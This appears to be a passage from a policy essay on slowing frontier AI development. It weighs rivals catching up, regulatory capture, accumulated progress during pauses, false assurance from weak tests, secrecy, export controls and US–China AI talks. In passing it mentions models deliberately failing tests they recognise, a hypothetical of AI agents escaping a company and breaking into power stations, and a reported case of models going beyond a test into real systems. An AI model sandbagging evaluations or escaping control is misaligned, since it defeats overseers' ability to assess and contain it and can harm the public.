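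If the leading developers slow down, trailing developers might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders' published methods and from the answers the leaders' models give. If followers lose half as much speed as the leaders, the leaders can delay twice as long before being caught, for between eight and 14 months. A four-month lead would allow a full year's delay only if followers lost two-thirds as much speed as the leaders. These fractions are guesses, and a company that invents its own methods would slow down less than one that copies.

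A delay would also hurt the leaders. Nicholas Decker advises delaying when a situation looks dangerous, but he assumes that the company has a lead. A company that has used up its lead would fall behind if it delayed. It would also lose revenue. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, up from $47 billion in May. If all of that growth came from better models, a three-month halt would leave the company earning about $4.5 billion a quarter less than it otherwise would have. A shared rule would reduce the loss, because customers could not switch to a better model from another company that had also stopped, but they could still switch to an open-weight model that was improving.

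Slowing down can reduce the total risk despite these drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a hurried leader finishes first, 7% if a leader who takes more time finishes first, and 30% if a careless follower does. If the follower has a 5% chance of finishing first while the leader hurries, the total risk is 11%. A slowdown lowers this total as long as the follower's chance of finishing first stays below about 17%.

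The argument also assumes that a small lead in AI matters a great deal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it. This is a good reply if a few months' lead brings only ordinary progress, but it is weaker if automated research can turn that lead into a decisive advantage.

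The catch-up argument therefore counts against any pacing rule that leaves out a serious rival, however well the rule is drafted. It is a weak objection to rules on secure test environments or incident alerts, because these barely slow developers down.

### Protecting incumbents and concentrating power

Sacks's other main charge is regulatory capture. Rules have fixed costs, such as paying people to write risk reports, and large companies can bear them more easily. If compliance cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate, but half that of a start-up with $100 million in revenue. The leading companies would also help write the rules, and would favour requirements they already met. A few companies and the government might end up deciding who could use the best AI, which Sacks calls "too powerful to centralize".

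The leading developers have a lot to protect. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Control over frontier models is already concentrated. In June, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Kahn reports that the British government has since been studying what harm losing access to such models would do. A shared rule that kept the strongest models from the public would give more people a reason to repeat such restrictions, although no shared rule caused the one in June.

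Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics in August. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, with exemptions for companies that have little revenue or spend little on training. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them closely, though he concedes that big chains find compliance easier. His comparison somewhat understates the barriers to entry in AI, where companies need billions of dollars' worth of chips. The cost of computing power already tends to concentrate the industry, as Amodei himself says, and rules would add to that concentration.

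Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. This would avoid creating a single powerful regulator. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Small companies could opt out if the costs were too high, but reckless companies could also opt out.

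The incumbency argument and the catch-up argument rarely both apply at full strength to the same rule. A limit on the leaders alone helps smaller companies catch up, while a limit on everyone protects the leaders' position but no longer lets careless companies overtake them. Sacks can still make both arguments without contradicting himself, because an American rule could burden American start-ups while Chinese developers ignored it. An exemption for small companies would deal with the burden on start-ups.

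Most of the argument that shared rules favor incumbents applies only to badly designed rules, such as those with high fixed costs or those the leading developers write alone. The worry about concentrated power applies to well-designed rules too, because any rule that keeps a dangerous model from the public leaves it with the people who built it.

### Stored progress

A pause can stop companies from using better chips and training methods but not from accumulating them. Larsen and colleagues raised this worry about a limit on perplexity, but it applies to other limits too.

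As an invented example, suppose that the computing power companies can afford doubles each year, and that better methods make it three times as effective. Effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. A company that trains two new models a year would normally take two steps, each to about 2.4 times the previous level. After a year's pause, it could go straight to six times the old level. That is the same level it would have reached without the pause, but nobody would have studied the intermediate model.

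How much progress accumulates under a rule depends on what the rule stops. If the pause also halted research on training methods, only chips would accumulate, and the first step afterwards would be a twofold increase, smaller than an ordinary step. Even if research continued, the accumulated progress would be a factor of about 1.6 after a 90-day wait and about 1.07 after Anthropic's 14-day wait. The danger is greatest when a long halt covers only training and ends all at once.

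Developers could also agree to resume raising capabilities in ordinary steps, with an examination at each one. A series of capability thresholds would do this, but as Larsen and colleagues warned, it wouldn't restrain a thief or a company that broke the agreement.

Safety research also accumulates during a pause. The larger jump in capability afterward is worth accepting if researchers learn more from a year studying today's models than they would have learned from the models that companies skipped. Amodei expects to learn a lot from current models, but some faults may appear only in more capable ones. The capability progress that builds up during a pause is therefore a reason to prefer slow, steady limits to sudden halts, and to limit capabilities research as well as training.

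### False assurance and weaker laws

A weak rule may do more harm than no rule if people trust it. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and a required test catches six. If nothing else changes, the test reduces harm because only four get through. But if companies trust the result so much that they give approved models far more freedom, and each of those four then does three times as much harm, total harm is 20% higher than without the test.

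Tests of AI models can't yet support that kind of trust. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the British government's AI Security Institute, which says its evaluations cannot certify that a model is safe. The paper also cites the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails at a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. Failure is now weaker evidence of safety than it was, because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose.

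A voluntary rule could also take the place of a stronger law. Berkowitz suggested in September that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were pleading to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Within three weeks, the companies had signed the White House accord, which has no penalties, and a federal AI bill had failed.

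The timing fits the argument but does not prove it, because the administration already preferred voluntary measures. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that Trump had ordered a voluntary testing scheme in June, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing.

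Voluntary rules can also lead to laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Amodei published his outline for a law two months after signing the accord, which suggests that his company did not see the accord as a substitute for legislation. Neither effort has produced any results so far.

Both forms of the argument are reasons to avoid vague rules and to avoid overselling good ones. An auditor can reduce false assurance by publishing what the tests did not cover. Displacement of legislation is harder to prevent, but companies could commit to supporting a law with the same terms, and an expiry date on the shared rules would force everyone to reconsider them.

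### Secrecy

Rules can give companies a reason to hide things. If a duty begins when a company releases a model, the company can use the model only internally. If a duty begins when a test finds a dangerous ability, the company can run fewer tests. At worst, the most capable systems would exist only inside companies or military laboratories, where few people could notice if something went wrong.

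No shared limit on training runs exists yet, so it is little comfort that nobody has caught a frontier developer hiding a run to get around one. Exemptions could make concealment a bigger problem. Kahn says the government could exempt models built for national security, but that this is probably a bad idea. It would put the most dangerous work where outsiders can see least.

Much of this depends on how the rules are written. Amodei's outline and the first layer of the White House accord avoid the first problem by covering models during training. Rules can also make it safer to admit a mistake than to hide it. American pilots who break a flight rule by accident can generally avoid a penalty if they report it to a NASA-run scheme within ten days. A similar scheme for AI would encourage companies to report near misses.

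But any limit that is a real burden gives somebody a reason to hide a breach, so good drafting can only reduce concealment, and inspectors have to find the breaches that are still hidden. The hardest case is a developer whose government won't admit inspectors.

### Export controls and rules for the frontier only

Export controls are the most popular answer to the catch-up argument. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage, and warns against an authoritarian victory built on American computing power. If controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their normal speed (an invented figure), American companies could slow to the same speed indefinitely and keep their whole lead, delaying their own progress by three months every year.

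The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, with several changes of policy, yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by only about four months this year. This suggests that the controls can't secure a lead of several years, though they may have helped, since the gap might have closed completely without them.

Controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a joint slowdown was really meant to keep China in second place.

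Amodei wants both export controls and coordination with China, and he thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees about the order. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and he would then go as slowly as possible without losing and try to slow China down.

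Lifland's plan has the advantage of testing whether China would agree, but a complete pause would use up the present lead over China in four to seven months. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles took two and a half years. For the lead to last, negotiators would have to work much faster than that, or China would have to slow down before anyone signed an agreement.

Rules that apply only at the frontier are a better answer to the incumbency argument than to this one. They also need to define the frontier carefully. A rule that applied to the three most capable companies would miss a model four months behind them, even though that model would have been the best in the world four months earlier. A fixed capability threshold would cover the model as soon as it became capable enough, if its developer's government enforced the rule.

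Many proposals define such a threshold by the number of calculations used to train a model. GCSP reports that South Korean law and a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, both use a reference point of around 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The lowest would cover models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the South Korean figure, and so would apply to many developers far from the frontier. Governments would have to keep lowering any such threshold as training methods improved.

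### What China and the United States have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. The American statement refers to "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the channel isn't limited to systems that outperform people.

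Before the summit, US and Chinese economic officials had discussed sharing early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

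None of this limits what either country's developers may build. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. The statements about the channel do not define an incident or specify how quickly one government must warn the other.

The channel could still prevent a disaster if, for example, AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese power stations. Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack, and a quick call could explain what had happened. There is also some precedent for further agreements following such a channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, though they did not limit their missiles until 1972.

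President Trump seems less worried about AI than President Xi. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control. This complicates the common view that the US is cautious about AI and China is indifferent to its risks.

### What Chinese developers and researchers say

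Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". No head of a leading Chinese developer has published anything like Amodei's plan, but Chinese researchers and some companies describe the danger in similar terms.

The clearest example is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to it. The report says there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence would stay controllable, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as a case of models going beyond a test and affecting real systems. It recommends caution in researching, developing and using anything that could lead to superintelligence until people have established that it is safe and controllable.

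This is close to what Altman and Brockman want, though a call for caution is much weaker than a limit. The report ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and treats catastrophic risks as uncertain. It leaves out military AI and says it does not represent the position of any person, institution or country. DeepSeek did not contribute to it. The report is therefore decent evidence that Chinese companies are willing to discuss limits in public, but it does not commit them to anything.

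Qiao and colleagues also want countries to coordinate their checks, so that outsiders can compare safety commitments and track whether developers keep them. Most governments are not ready for this. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the report examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. An incident channel is of little use to a government that doesn't hear about incidents from its own companies.

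Some Chinese rules already resemble Western ones. GCSP reports that a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and the organisation Concordia requires developers to test for extreme risks before release, and that Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. Kahn says that China's laws on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. These examples weaken Sacks's claim that China will not accept constraints, but none of them slows Chinese developers.

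Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that could slow AI development above a set threshold of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of all development above the threshold and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. Both governments would have to let the network examine their most valuable companies, which is far more than a hotline would require.

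The type of limit would affect China's incentive to sign a treaty. If both countries had to slow down by the same amount, China would stay behind for as long as the treaty lasted. Under a fixed ceiling, Chinese developers could keep advancing until they reached it, and the two countries would then be level. China would probably prefer the ceiling, but the United States would have to give up the lead that Amodei says pacing can preserve.
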